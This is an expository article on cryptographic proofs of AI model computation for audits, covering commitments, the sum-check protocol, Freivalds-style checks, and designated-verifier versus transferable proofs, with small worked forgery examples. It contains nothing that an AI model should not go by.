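# Designated-verifier and publicly verifiable proofs of what an AI model computed

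## What is proved about a model, and to whom

A proof of model computation is cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a particular AI model correctly. Whoever ran the model produces the proof, and someone else checks it, usually with far less work than running the model would take. The technique comes from verifiable computing, a branch of cryptography that dates from the 1980s and develops ways for the owner of a small computer to check the work of a large one that somebody else controls. Its use on AI models is more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins its history in 2017 with SafetyNets, a system for neural networks, and reviews 27 representative studies up to August 2025.

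A neural network is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. Its output depends on the input and on the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of weights.

Suppose that a company sells access to such a model and keeps the weights secret, since a rival with a copy would have the product. An auditor tests the model on a set of questions and reports a score. A regulator who never examines the model relies on that report to approve its sale, and the public relies on the regulator. The company wants a good score, and it can cheat by letting the auditor test a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mention a version of this called "fairwashing", in which a provider serves a biased model to its users but gives the auditor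 an unbiased one.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar case. A financial institution must show an auditing company that its credit risk scores come from the approved model, without disclosing the model's parameters. The example ends when the auditor issues a compliance certificate. Here, the regulator and the public come after the auditor, and neither took part in the test.

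### The statement

Before the audit the company publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each proof then establishes one sentence: the weights fixed by this commitment, run on this input, give this output. In symbols, let c be the commitment, x the input and y the output. The company proves that it knows weights θ and a random string r such that

Com(θ, r) = c and f(θ, x) = y,

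where Com is the procedure that computes the commitment and f is the model's architecture, the recipe that turns weights and input into an output. The values c, x and y are public. The company keeps θ and r to itself.

Both equations are necessary. If the company proved only the second, it could use any weights that produce y, and it could easily build a network that does. In the scheme Peng and colleagues describe, the proved computation therefore first recomputes the commitment from the hidden weights, compares it with the public one, and only then runs the model. The same form works for a test score, where x is a whole test set and y is the score. It also works for training, where the hidden input is the training data and the output is a commitment to the new weights.

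The two equations describe only the computation. If the model answers that Lyon is the capital of France, a valid proof shows only that the committed weights gave that answer. Similarly, a proof that a model scored 98 per cent on a safety test shows that the arithmetic was correct for those questions. It does not show whether the questions were good or whether the model is safe.

The score itself is often in dispute. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, point out that a company and an auditor may label the same output differently, especially in tests of safety, ethics or cultural appropriateness, where people disagree about whether a right answer exists. Cryptography cannot settle whose labels are right, but the paper's protocols tolerate some disagreement. Suppose the two sides' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, may differ by any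 amount on 2 per cent of inputs and by at most 0.01 on the rest. The mean disagreement is then at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. The protocol works only if the largest error the auditor will accept in a claimed score and the smallest error it must catch are more than twice that far apart, or about six percentage points.

A proof about committed weights also doesn't show which weights the company uses to serve its paying customers, which is a separate problem with its own remedies. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proof as one item on the auditor's checklist, along with questions such as where the approved inputs came from and whether the proved statement matches what the regulation requires.

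### Prover, verifier and what each can count on

The prover is the party that ran the computation and wants to be believed, in this case the company. The verifier checks the proof. At first this is the auditor, though a regulator, a customer or a newspaper might also want to check it. In the basic setting, the two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the proof.

In the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) requires any proof system to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts when the statement is true and the prover follows the rules. For example, if the model scored 91 per cent, the company can convince the auditor that it did. Soundness means that the verifier has only a very small probability of accepting a false statement, whatever the prover does. The largest such probability is called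 the soundness error.

With a soundness error of 1/2, a lying company can pass the auditor's check half the time. If the auditor repeats the check 128 times with fresh random choices and rejects at the first failure, the error falls to 2⁻¹²⁸, less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Theorists accept an error of 1/3, since repetition can always shrink it, but Thaler gives 2⁻¹²⁸ as an example of what cryptographic practice needs, because one successful forgery can be catastrophic. The soundness error is a probability over the verifier's random choices, not a measure of how often the model misbehaves.

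Many practical systems are sound only against provers with limited computing power. A company able to break the underlying cryptography, for instance by finding two inputs with the same hash, could forge a proof. Thaler calls such systems "arguments" and reserves "proof" for systems that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Writers on machine learning generally call both proofs.

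Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The auditor learns that the score was 91 per cent but learns none of the model's weights. The formal definition requires a simulator, an efficient program that receives only the statement and produces records of a conversation between prover and verifier that nobody can tell from real ones. The auditor could therefore get the same information by running the simulator itself as it could from a real conversation.

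Much still remains public. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about the training of language models, the architecture, the text sequences used for the check and the rules for rounding numbers are all public, and the auditor rebuilds them itself. The weights and every intermediate value stay hidden, and the auditor receives one number. Zero knowledge also does not hide what the proved statement itself discloses. If the company proves ten thousand individual outputs, the auditor sees all of them and may draw inferences from them.

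The commitment must be binding, so that the company cannot later produce different weights that fit it, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it. A simple version combines the weights with a long random string and publishes a cryptographic hash of the result. The random string is needed for hiding because, without it, anyone with a suspected copy of the weights could hash the copy and see whether it matched. *zkLLMPoT* draws a fresh random value for every row of numbers it commits.

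An owner who knew the test questions could tune the model to them, so Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner finishes training before anyone collects the test data and changes nothing afterwards. If a company publishes its commitment before the auditor picks the questions, binding prevents it from tuning the model to them under that commitment. In ZkAudit, a system that the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the provider first commits to the training data and the weights and proves that the training produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function computed on the committed data and weights, and the provider answers with another proof.

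### From a network to arithmetic

Proof systems of this kind handle additions and multiplications in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The usual example is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Thaler's example, with p = 17, is 2 × 3² + 4 = 22, which becomes 5. In the same field, 2 × 9 = 18 becomes 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9. Field arithmetic is exact, so two parties who do the same calculation get the same answer.

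Most of a neural network fits this form well. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming values by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. Across the layer, the multiplications and additions amount to multiplying the weight matrix by the list of incoming values. Since weights are fractions, the company first scales them up and rounds them to whole numbers, a step called quantisation. For example, weights 0.5 and −0.25 and incoming values 3 and 2 give a total of 1. Scaled by 4, the weights become 2 and −1, and −1 is 16 in the field with p = 17. The total is now 2 × 3 + 16 × 2 = 38, which is 4 in the field, and dividing by the scale of 4 gives back 1. Real systems choose p large enough that different totals never become the same number in the field. The verifier can then check the matrix products without redoing them by using the sum-check protocol,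 an interactive proof about large sums.

The non-linear functions take extra work. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, but a finite field has no negative numbers. In the example above, 16 stands for both −1 and 16. Most systems therefore use a lookup table that lists every permitted pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (2026) reports more than 100 million multiplications in a single pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and handles the non-linear steps with tables covering the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. The tables changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

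The audit's proof covers the rounded model, but the company may well be serving the original. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error from rounding at up to one part in a thousand with current tools, and they want whoever designs the audit to check that this is below the threshold that matters for the regulation. An error that size could change the decision for a credit applicant right at the cut-off.

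### Why the auditor does not simply run the model

If the company published its weights, much of this machinery would be unnecessary because, as *zkComposer* (2026) observes, users could rerun the model and check the response themselves. But the company in the example will not publish them, and even an auditor who received them in confidence could not share them with a skeptical public.

Hardware is the other obstacle. Anchuri and colleagues consider a cloud customer whose own machine is far too small to run the model. A proof shifts the burden to the company. They estimate that generating a general-purpose proof typically takes a thousand times the original computation or more, and cite about 15 minutes to prove one inference (a run of the trained model) with a language model of up to 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof is much faster. For VeriLoRA, a system that proves the fine-tuning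 of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues report under 600 seconds per sample to prove and under 4 seconds to verify. For a much smaller credit model, with 7,800 parameters, Scaramuzza and colleagues generated a proof on a desktop machine in about 0.7 seconds and checked it in about 0.15.

This overhead still keeps the technique out of everyday services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of methods for governing AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined sells such proofs, and it describes the overhead for the largest models as orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Overhead matters less in an audit than in a live chatbot, because audits are occasional and nobody is waiting for a reply. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise consider full zero-knowledge proofs the right tool for audits on demand.

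The auditor's labour also matters, especially when people have to grade the answers. An auditor working alone needs on the order of 10,000 graded answers to determine a score to within one percentage point. In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the company grades that many answers and the auditor grades only on the order of 100. If the data is collected in the field, however, the auditor still has to draw all the questions.

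If a model's weights are open and the hardware to run it is available, anyone who doubts a result can recompute it, so it matters much less whether a proof convinces one party or everybody. Sceptics may have only the proof to rely on when the weights are secret or the model is too large for them to run.

### Two kinds of proof

A designated-verifier proof can convince only a verifier chosen in advance, because anyone else would know that verifier could have forged it. Typically the verifier picked the random challenges or holds a secret key. If a company gives an auditor such a proof of its model's score, the auditor can be sure of the score, but a regulator has only the auditor's word for it. Anyone, including the regulator, can check a publicly verifiable proof at any later time, using public information and without talking to the company.

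The value of either kind of proof in the company's case depends on three assumptions. The first is that the company cannot predict or steer the random values that test its answers. The second concerns what the verifier must hold (a commitment, a summary computed from the weights, or the weights themselves) and how it knows that this belongs to the right model. The third is that the auditor does not collude with the company. An auditor who shares its secrets with the company may help a false score pass, and the people relying on the audit need to know whether they could find out.

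## Random challenges that the prover must not foresee

Proofs of model computation rely on random values that the company cannot predict, but systems differ in how long those values must stay hidden. In the sum-check protocol, the values only need to be unpredictable until the company has sent the message they will test, and the auditor can publish them afterwards. A simple check with a stored key uses the same secret values for many proofs, so the company must not learn them for as long as the auditor keeps using them. The term "secret randomness" can refer to either kind.

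### The sum-check protocol on a matrix product

Suppose that one layer of a network has a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix W, which the company applies to 4096 inputs at once, such as one for each token (a word or part of a word) in a long text. These inputs are the columns of a matrix B, and the company claims that WB = C. Recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes 4096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) contains a sum-check protocol for matrix products that lets the auditor check C without recomputing it and adds little to the company's work.

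The protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial. For a 2 by 2 matrix M, the polynomial is

M(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)M₀₀ + (1 − u)v M₀₁ + u(1 − v)M₁₀ + uv M₁₁.

If u and v are each 0 or 1, the formula picks out a single entry of the matrix. At any other point of the field it generally gives a mixture of all four. A 4096 by 4096 matrix works in the same way, but u and v each stand for twelve variables, because it takes twelve bits to number 4096 rows or columns. The three polynomials for W, B and C then satisfy

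C(u, v) = Σ W(u, b) · B(b, v),

where the sum runs over all 4096 strings b of twelve bits. When u and v consist of bits, this is just the usual rule for multiplying matrices. Both sides have degree at most one in every variable, and polynomials of that form that agree on all the bits agree everywhere.

The company first fixes C by sending it or committing to it. The auditor draws random field elements for u and v only after this, then sends them to the company. C(u, v) is now a single number, and the company must show that the sum on the right equals that number.

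In the first round, the company replaces the first bit of b with a variable X and adds up the terms for the 2048 settings of the other eleven bits. Each term is a product of two factors that are linear in X, so the sum is a polynomial g₁(X) of degree at most 2, and three numbers are enough to describe it. The auditor checks that the degree is at most 2 and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed total, then draws a random challenge r₁ and sends it to the company.

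The company must now show that g₁(r₁) is the correct sum of the 2048 terms that remain when r₁ replaces the first bit. The second round replaces the second bit in the same way and leaves 1024 terms. After twelve rounds only one term remains, W(u, r) · B(r, v), where r is the list of twelve challenges. The auditor compares this product with the last claimed value, g₁₂(r₁₂), and accepts if they match.

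Over the twelve rounds, the company sends 36 numbers. For the last comparison, the auditor needs one value each from W's polynomial and B's polynomial. An auditor who holds the matrices can compute both, with work roughly proportional to the 17 million entries in each matrix. If the weights are secret, the company supplies the value for W and proves that it is consistent with the commitment.

In a deep network, the auditor doesn't need to see the intermediate matrices either. In *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023), the proof works backwards from the output. The proof for each layer ends with a claim about that layer's input at one random point, and the proof for the previous layer starts from that claim. The auditor itself evaluates only the model's input and output.

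### The soundness error

Suppose the claimed total is false. The honest polynomial would fail the auditor's first check, so the company has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the probability that the random challenge is one of those points is at most 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If it is any other point, the company enters the next round with another false claim. Over twelve rounds, the company's chance of escaping detection is at most 24/|F|.

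The soundness error of sum-check is at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of this bound, along with a proof that an honest prover always succeeds.

The random starting point adds a little more error. A false matrix C could by chance have the same value at (u, v) as the true one, with probability at most 24/|F| because there are 24 variables. The total error for the matrix product is therefore at most 48/|F|, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁷ in a field of about 2⁶¹ elements. A model with a hundred such products would have an error of at most about 2 in 10¹⁵. For comparison, *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* reports an error below 2⁻⁴⁵, about 3 in 10¹⁴, for its implementation.

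Drawing challenges from a larger field reduces the error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the outputs of language models with about 32 billion parameters, and does most of the arithmetic in a field of about 2³¹ elements because computers handle numbers of that size quickly. Challenges from that field would give an error of up to 1 in 45 million for the same matrix product, so *Sable* draws its sum-check challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which would reduce the error to about 2⁻¹¹⁸. It needs the smaller error because it replaces the live auditor's challenges with hashes (the Fiat–Shamir transformation), so a cheating company could retry in private.

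The bound also depends on the auditor's check of the degree. In arithmetic modulo 101, X¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every X except 0. Without that check, the company could add 3(1 − X¹⁰⁰) to the honest polynomial, which would raise the value at 0 by 3 and leave every other value unchanged. It could then claim a total that was 3 too high and pass the audit for 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

The protocol is not zero knowledge, however small its error, because the numbers the company sends depend on its weights. Solberg estimates that repeatedly opening the same commitment in this way would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable in its current form is therefore meant for models with open weights. Balbás and colleagues describe how to add zero knowledge by masking the values the auditor sees.

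### A forgery with one foreseen challenge

These bounds all assume that the company sends each polynomial before it knows that round's challenge. If it knows a challenge r in advance, it can always hide a false total in that round.

Let s(X) be the honest polynomial for the round, and suppose that the company has claimed a total that is too high by d. It needs an error polynomial e(X) to add to s(X). The values e(0) and e(1) must add up to d, so that the false total passes the auditor's check, and e(r) must be 0, so that the lie has vanished by the next round. A straight line is enough:

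e(X) = d(X − r)/(1 − 2r).

The numerators at 0 and 1 are −dr and d(1 − r), which add up to d(1 − 2r). Dividing by 1 − 2r leaves d. The formula fails only if r is 1/2 in the field, and then a polynomial of degree 2 works instead.

A small example modulo 101 shows the whole forgery. Let the weights be W = [[3, 5], [2, 7]], with the rows in order, and let the inputs be B = [[1, 0], [6, 1]]. The true product is [[33, 5], [44, 7]], but the company claims [[33, 4], [44, 7]]. The auditor picks the point u = 2, v = 3. There the claimed matrix has the value

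2 × 33 − 3 × 4 − 4 × 44 + 6 × 7 = −80,

which is 21 modulo 101. The true matrix has the value −83, or 18, so the company has to defend a total that is 3 too high.

With 2 by 2 matrices, there is only one round. The honest polynomial is s(X) = (1 + 8X)(−2 − 7X). Modulo 101, s(0) = 99 and s(1) = 20, which add up to 18. If the company sends this polynomial, the auditor rejects it because the sum must equal the claimed value, 21.

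Now suppose that the company knows the challenge will be r = 7. Then 1 − 2r = −13, and dividing 3 by −13 modulo 101 gives 93, so the error polynomial is e(X) = 93(X − 7). Its values at 0 and 1 are 56 and 48, which add up to 104, or 3 modulo 101. The company sends g(X) = s(X) + e(X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 54 and 68. They add up to 122, or 21, as the auditor expects. The auditor then sends the challenge 7. Since e(7) = 0, g(7) and s(7) both equal 22. The auditor also gets 22 when it computes W(2, 7) · B(7, 3), so it accepts a false product.

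If the challenge had been 8 instead, g(8) would have been 60, but the auditor would have calculated 68. If the company cannot foresee the challenge, it can pass this round with probability at most 2/101.

In a longer sum-check, the company can cheat if it foresees any one of the challenges. In each round before that one, it keeps the false claim consistent by adding half of the current error to the polynomial as a constant. In the round whose challenge it knows, it uses e(X) to remove the error, and it sends honest messages from then on.

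Foreseeing the starting point is just as useful to a cheating prover. At the point (2, 3), the matrix [[36, 7], [44, 7]] has the value 18, the same as the true product, because the changes to its first two entries cancel out. A company that knew the point beforehand could claim this matrix and follow the rest of the protocol honestly. Balbás and colleagues therefore require the prover to fix the data before it sees the random point.

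The prover must not control the model's own randomness either. Language models often choose each token partly at random, and a company that controlled those choices could rerun a test question until it got a good answer, then prove only that run. Solberg's system derives the seed for those choices from a value that the client supplies.

In the live form of sum-check, the auditor must therefore stay online while the company produces the proof, because it has to receive each polynomial before it sends the next challenge. For a model with a hundred matrix products of this size, proving them one after another would take 1,200 rounds, though computers can exchange that many messages quickly. The auditor also needs a good source of random numbers, because if the company can reconstruct the generator's output, it can foresee the challenges.

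Once a round is over, knowing its challenge doesn't help the company cheat, because the company has already sent the polynomial and cannot change it, and the next proof will use new challenges. The auditor uses only its random numbers, the messages, and the values of W, B and C needed for its checks, so it has no key to protect between proofs.

### A check with a stored secret

Now suppose that the company applies W to one input at a time and returns y = Wx. The auditor draws a random row of numbers s once, computes t = sW and stores both. Whenever the company returns an answer y for an input x, the auditor accepts if

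s · y = t · x,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A correct answer always passes, because s · (Wx) and (sW) · x are the same number. The method is a variant of a check for matrix products that Freivalds published in 1977.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, computing t takes about 17 million multiplications, as many as computing Wx once. After that, each check takes 8,192 multiplications. In this simple form, the auditor needs the weights once, to compute t.

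Take W = [[3, 5], [2, 7]] again, modulo 101, with the input x = (1, 6). The correct answer is y = (33, 44). The auditor's secret is s = (4, 9), so t = (30, 83). The two sides of the check are

4 × 33 + 9 × 44 = 528 and 30 × 1 + 83 × 6 = 528,

or 23 modulo 101, and the auditor accepts.

A company that knows s can add (9, −4) to the answer without changing s · y, because 4 × 9 − 9 × 4 = 0. The resulting false answer, (42, 40), also passes the check, since 4 × 42 + 9 × 40 = 528. For a layer with 4096 outputs, the company could choose 4095 of them freely and adjust the last one to pass the check, provided that the last entry of s is not zero.

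A company that does not know s has to guess. Any particular error passes for 101 of the 10,201 possible values of s, so the guess succeeds with probability 1/101. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the probability is about 1/2⁶¹, or 4 in 10¹⁹.

The auditor sends no challenge in this check, so it can be offline while the company computes the answers and check them a month later. But it must keep s secret for as long as it relies on s. If s leaks, the company can forge every later answer for this matrix, and the check won't detect the forgeries. The company should not learn t either, since anyone who knows both W and t can usually solve for s.

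The same calculation can also work without a lasting secret. The auditor can draw a new s after receiving each answer and publish it as soon as the check is over. But it then has to compute a new t every time, which takes as much computation as Wx itself. If the auditor keeps s secret, it computes t only once. In an audit with a fixed set of 10,000 inputs, the auditor can compute t once and still reveal s. The company first sends all 10,000 answers for the layer, and the auditor then draws one s, computes t, checks every answer and publishes s afterwards.

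### Public coins and private coins

In a public-coin protocol, the verifier reveals each random value as soon as it uses it. Sum-check is public-coin because the auditor sends only random field elements. In a private-coin protocol, such as the check with a stored s, the verifier hides some of its random values from the prover.

A private coin need not stay secret forever, though. In a classic protocol, which *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) uses as an illustration, the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ in more than the names of their dots. The verifier secretly picks one network, renames its dots at random and asks which of the two it was. If the networks differ only in those names, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time, but it would always pass if it could see the verifier's choice. The verifier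 therefore has to hide its choice until the prover answers, but can reveal it afterwards.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that any statement that can be proved with hidden coins can also, in principle, be proved with public ones. In the example of the two networks, the verifier has twice as many possible messages to choose from if the networks differ (assuming that neither has any symmetry), so the prover can instead show that this number is large. The verifier openly picks a random hash function and a target value, and the prover looks for a possible message that hashes to the target. The prover is more likely to find one when there are twice as many candidates.

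The theorem puts no practical limit on the honest prover's work. With 20 dots, the prover has about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible messages to search, whereas in the original protocol it only had to match one network against two. Vadhan (2000) showed in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* that any general conversion that treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes must add some extra work of this kind. Arnon and Rothblum extended the result to proofs in which the honest prover must be efficient, which is the case that matters for a company running a large model. Their result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Particular protocols can still have conversions that add little work for the prover, for instance when the verifier uses very few random bits.

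Sum-check needs no conversion. The theorem offers little help for the check with a stored secret s, because it concerns a single exchange, but storing s is useful because the auditor can reuse it for thousands of answers.

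## When a proof can be passed on to someone else

At the end of a live audit, the auditor has a transcript, the full record of the company's messages and the auditor's challenges. A regulator who took no part in the audit can read the transcript and redo every check. The proof is transferable if this gives the regulator good reason to believe the score. It is deniable if the auditor could have produced the transcript without the company, since the transcript is then no evidence that the company proved anything. *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* (Pass, 2003) calls a protocol deniable if it is zero knowledge and the verifier itself can run the simulator, the program that writes imitation transcripts.

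Whether a proof can be passed on does not depend on whether the two sides exchange messages. *VOW* (2026) describes an interactive check for watermarks, the statistical patterns that some AI providers hide in their models' text. The auditor sends disguised values computed from the text, and the provider returns its results with a proof that they match its public key. A later reviewer can recompute the values from the text and check that proof, so the record convinces people who were not there. In the check with a stored secret row s, the company receives no challenge and sends only its answers. Those answers would not convince a regulator who learned s, because the auditor could have used s to make up false answers that pass.

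Zero knowledge does not guarantee deniability either. Many non-interactive proofs rely on a public random string or a hash function that everyone shares. The security argument lets the simulator choose the string or control the hash function, which a real auditor cannot do. As Pass observes, someone who receives such a proof gains the ability to send it to someone else. The proof may reveal nothing about the weights and still convince everyone who reads it. Pass also proved that a deniable proof generally needs at least two messages when the shared hash function is treated as perfectly random. One message can be enough if the verifier has its own key.

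### What a recording proves

*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* (Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, 1990) tells a story about a cave with two passages and a secret door between them. Mick Ali wants to convince a television reporter that he knows the words that open the door, without revealing them. He walks down one passage, out of sight. The reporter then tosses a coin and calls out which passage he must return by. Someone who did not know the words would fail half the time. They repeat the test forty times, and Mick succeeds every time. The chance of doing that by luck is less than one in a trillion.

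A rival reporter films the same scene with an actor who does not know the words, and cuts the failed takes. About eighty takes yield forty successes. When both films are shown in court, nobody can tell which is genuine. The first reporter tossed the coin and so had good reason to be convinced, but the court sees only a film that could have been faked.

Editing stops working if the reporter has many more calls to choose from, because in a cave with a trillion passages the actor would almost never guess right. But the rival and the actor can still agree on the call before filming, and then they need only one take.

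The same trick works for sum-check. A regulator who rechecks the forgery's arithmetic modulo 101 will find no mistake, because the transcript doesn't show when the company learned the challenge.

Agreeing on the challenges requires both the company and the auditor. If the protocol is deniable, the auditor can also write the whole transcript alone, typically by choosing the challenges first and composing messages to fit them. It could even write a transcript for a company that had never heard of the auditor.

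In machine learning, a proof can also be hard to pass on because it depends on the verifier's data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) discusses earlier protocols in which a verifier with little data checks a model that someone else trained. The verifier asks the trainer to label examples, and hides among them some whose labels it already knows. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trainer knew which examples were the hidden ones. Even outsiders who trust the verifier may worry that its data does not represent their own situation. The paper therefore develops certificates that any user can check.

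### The statement, or the verifier's key

The idea of a designated verifier grew out of undeniable signatures, which David Chaum and Hans van Antwerpen invented in 1989. Unlike an ordinary digital signature, which anyone can check, an undeniable signature can be checked only with the signer's help. For example, a software vendor could sign its programs as free of viruses and confirm the signature only to paying customers. The signer can also prove that a forged signature is false, but it cannot prove this of a genuine one.

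Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996), in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, wanted the signer to control who could be convinced. To convince only Bob that a statement is true, Alice proves the weaker claim that "the statement is true, or I know Bob's secret key". In an audit, the company would prove that "the score is 91 per cent, or I know the auditor's secret key". The auditor knows that its key has not leaked, so it concludes that the score is right. If it hands the proof to a newspaper, the newspaper has no reason to be convinced, because the auditor knows the key and could have made the same kind of proof for any score.

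To build such a proof, they use a commitment with a trapdoor:

c = g^w · y^r mod p.

Here w is the committed value and r is a random number. The auditor's secret key is x and its public key is y = g^x mod p. Both p and q are primes, and the powers of g repeat after q steps, so exponents only matter modulo q. The company cannot open c in two ways, because two openings (w, r) and (w′, r′) would let it compute the secret key as x = (w − w′)/(r′ − r). The auditor already knows x, so it can open c as any w′ by using r′ = r + (w − w′)/x.

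For example, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. If the auditor's secret key is 7, its public key is 2⁷ = 128, or 13 modulo 23. A commitment to w = 3 with r = 4 is 2³ × 13⁴, or 6 modulo 23. The auditor can also open it as w′ = 5 with r′ = 10, since 2⁵ × 13¹⁰ is also 6 modulo 23. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The non-interactive version of the 1996 scheme proves that an undeniable signature is valid. The signer has a secret key a and a public key A = g^a, and its signature on a message m is s = m^a, all modulo p. It picks random w, r and t, then computes

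c = g^w · y^r, G = g^t, M = m^t, h = hash(c, G, M), d = t + a(h + w) mod q.

The prover sends w, r, G, M and d. The auditor recomputes c and h, and accepts if G · A^(h+w) = g^d and M · s^(h+w) = m^d.

The challenge in this proof is the sum h + w. The signer has to fix w inside c before it learns h, so it cannot control the sum. The auditor can forge a proof because it can choose the sum first, construct G and M to fit it, compute h, and then open c to the w that gives the chosen sum.

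With the same small numbers, let a = 3, so that A = 8, and let m = 3. The genuine signature is 27, or 4 modulo 23. The auditor wants a proof for the false signature 9. It chooses 5 as the sum and 6 as d, and sets c = 6, G = 4 and M = 2. If the hash is 2, the auditor needs w = 3, so it opens c with w = 3 and r = 4. Both checks hold because, modulo 23, 4 × 8⁵ and 2⁶ are both 18, and 2 × 9⁵ and 3⁶ are both 16. For any other hash value, the auditor would have opened c with different values of w and r.

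The paper's definition covers every way Bob might try to convince an outsider, Cindy. Bob is a designated verifier if, for any protocol among Alice, Bob and Cindy in which Bob proves the statement to Cindy, he could run another protocol with Cindy, without Alice, whose transcripts Cindy cannot distinguish from those of the first.

Bob cannot convince Cindy that Alice made a proof by giving her his secret key. Cindy could then forge proofs herself, but she still would not know whether Alice or Bob made the one she has. If the company instead encrypts a publicly verifiable proof for the auditor alone, the auditor can still decrypt it and pass it on.

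Recent papers often blur this difference. *A Lattice-based Designated Verifier zkSNARK from Standard Assumptions* (Ahmadi, Eghlidos and colleagues, 2025) describes designated-verifier zk-SNARKs (short, non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs) as proofs that only an authorised party can check. *Designated-Verifier zk-SNARKs Made Easy* (Li and Zhang, 2024) shows that in a widely used construction, anyone who obtains the verifier's secret key can tell that a proof came from the prover. It calls a system "strong" if its proofs stay deniable after the key leaks, although the 1996 definition already required that.

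Jakobsson and colleagues exclude two attacks. In the "suicide attack", Bob destroys every other copy of himself, gives Cindy his secret data and then self-destructs, so Cindy in effect becomes Bob. In the "demon attack", Cindy locks Bob up, lets him communicate only with her, and forces him to do certain calculations and prove that he did them correctly, so she knows that he forged nothing. The paper assumes that Bob keeps enough control to compute and communicate freely, since an attacker with total control over him has already won.

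Ordinary hardware has made something like the demon attack more practical. Many devices can use remote attestation to certify to a distant party which program they are running. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) showed that one party to a deniable conversation can use this feature to produce a record that outsiders can verify, without the other party noticing. An auditor could probably do the same by keeping its key inside a certified program that uses the key only for honest checking.

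### Signed challenges, live relays and unknown keys

An auditor might sign its challenges to make the transcript more convincing. The signature shows who sent a challenge, but not when the auditor chose it. The auditor could have given the signed challenge to the company a week earlier, or signed the challenges in a transcript it wrote alone. If the company signs its messages too, it can no longer deny taking part in the session, but it and the auditor could still have staged it.

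The regulator needs evidence that the company's message came before the challenge. The auditor can provide it by computing each challenge as a hash of the company's message, which looks like a random number to the company. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, nobody staging the session could find a message whose hash matched a challenge prepared in advance. The two-passage cave has only two possible challenges, so someone staging a scene would find a match in two attempts on average, and the transcript would still prove nothing. For a protocol to be deniable, the simulator must also work for verifiers who choose their challenges in ways like this.

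*Composability and On-Line Deniability of Authentication* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2009) describes a public bulletin board that time-stamps every entry and gives it an unpredictable identifier. A dishonest receiver posts each of the sender's messages there and derives its replies from the identifiers. The board then shows that the exchange took place. No one can retry in secret, because every failed attempt would stay on the board.

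Outsiders can also join in while the session is running. Suppose that the auditor and two newspapers each contribute a random number, and combine them so that none of the three can control the resulting challenge. Each newspaper can then be as sure of the result as the auditor is, although the company thinks it is talking to the auditor alone. Jakobsson and colleagues name such hidden co-verifiers as the reason why interaction alone does not designate a verifier: the prover decides when a check takes place, but not who is convinced by it, or how many. (Auditors who want to share one proof can use the same joint draw openly.)

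Liskov and Micali (2008), in *Online-Untransferable Signatures*, distinguish an online transfer, in which a proof is passed on during the session, from an offline transfer after the session has ended. In their example, Berkeley makes Alice a signed job offer, and she wants to use it to get a better one from Stanford. She can relay messages between the two universities and let Stanford choose the challenges, so if the protocol would convince Alice, it will also convince Stanford.

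Designating the auditor as verifier prevents it from convincing a newspaper by relaying the newspaper's challenges to the company, provided that the auditor knows its own key. The auditor can use that key to answer a challenge immediately without contacting the company, so the newspaper learns nothing from a correct answer.

An auditor who wants to pass proofs on therefore has a reason not to know its own secret key. Jakobsson and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. The auditor and the newspaper can generate the key together, with the newspaper keeping its share secret, or the auditor can show that it made the public key without learning the secret key. Either way, the newspaper knows that the auditor could not have proved the second half of "the statement is true, or I know the auditor's key", so the first half must be true.

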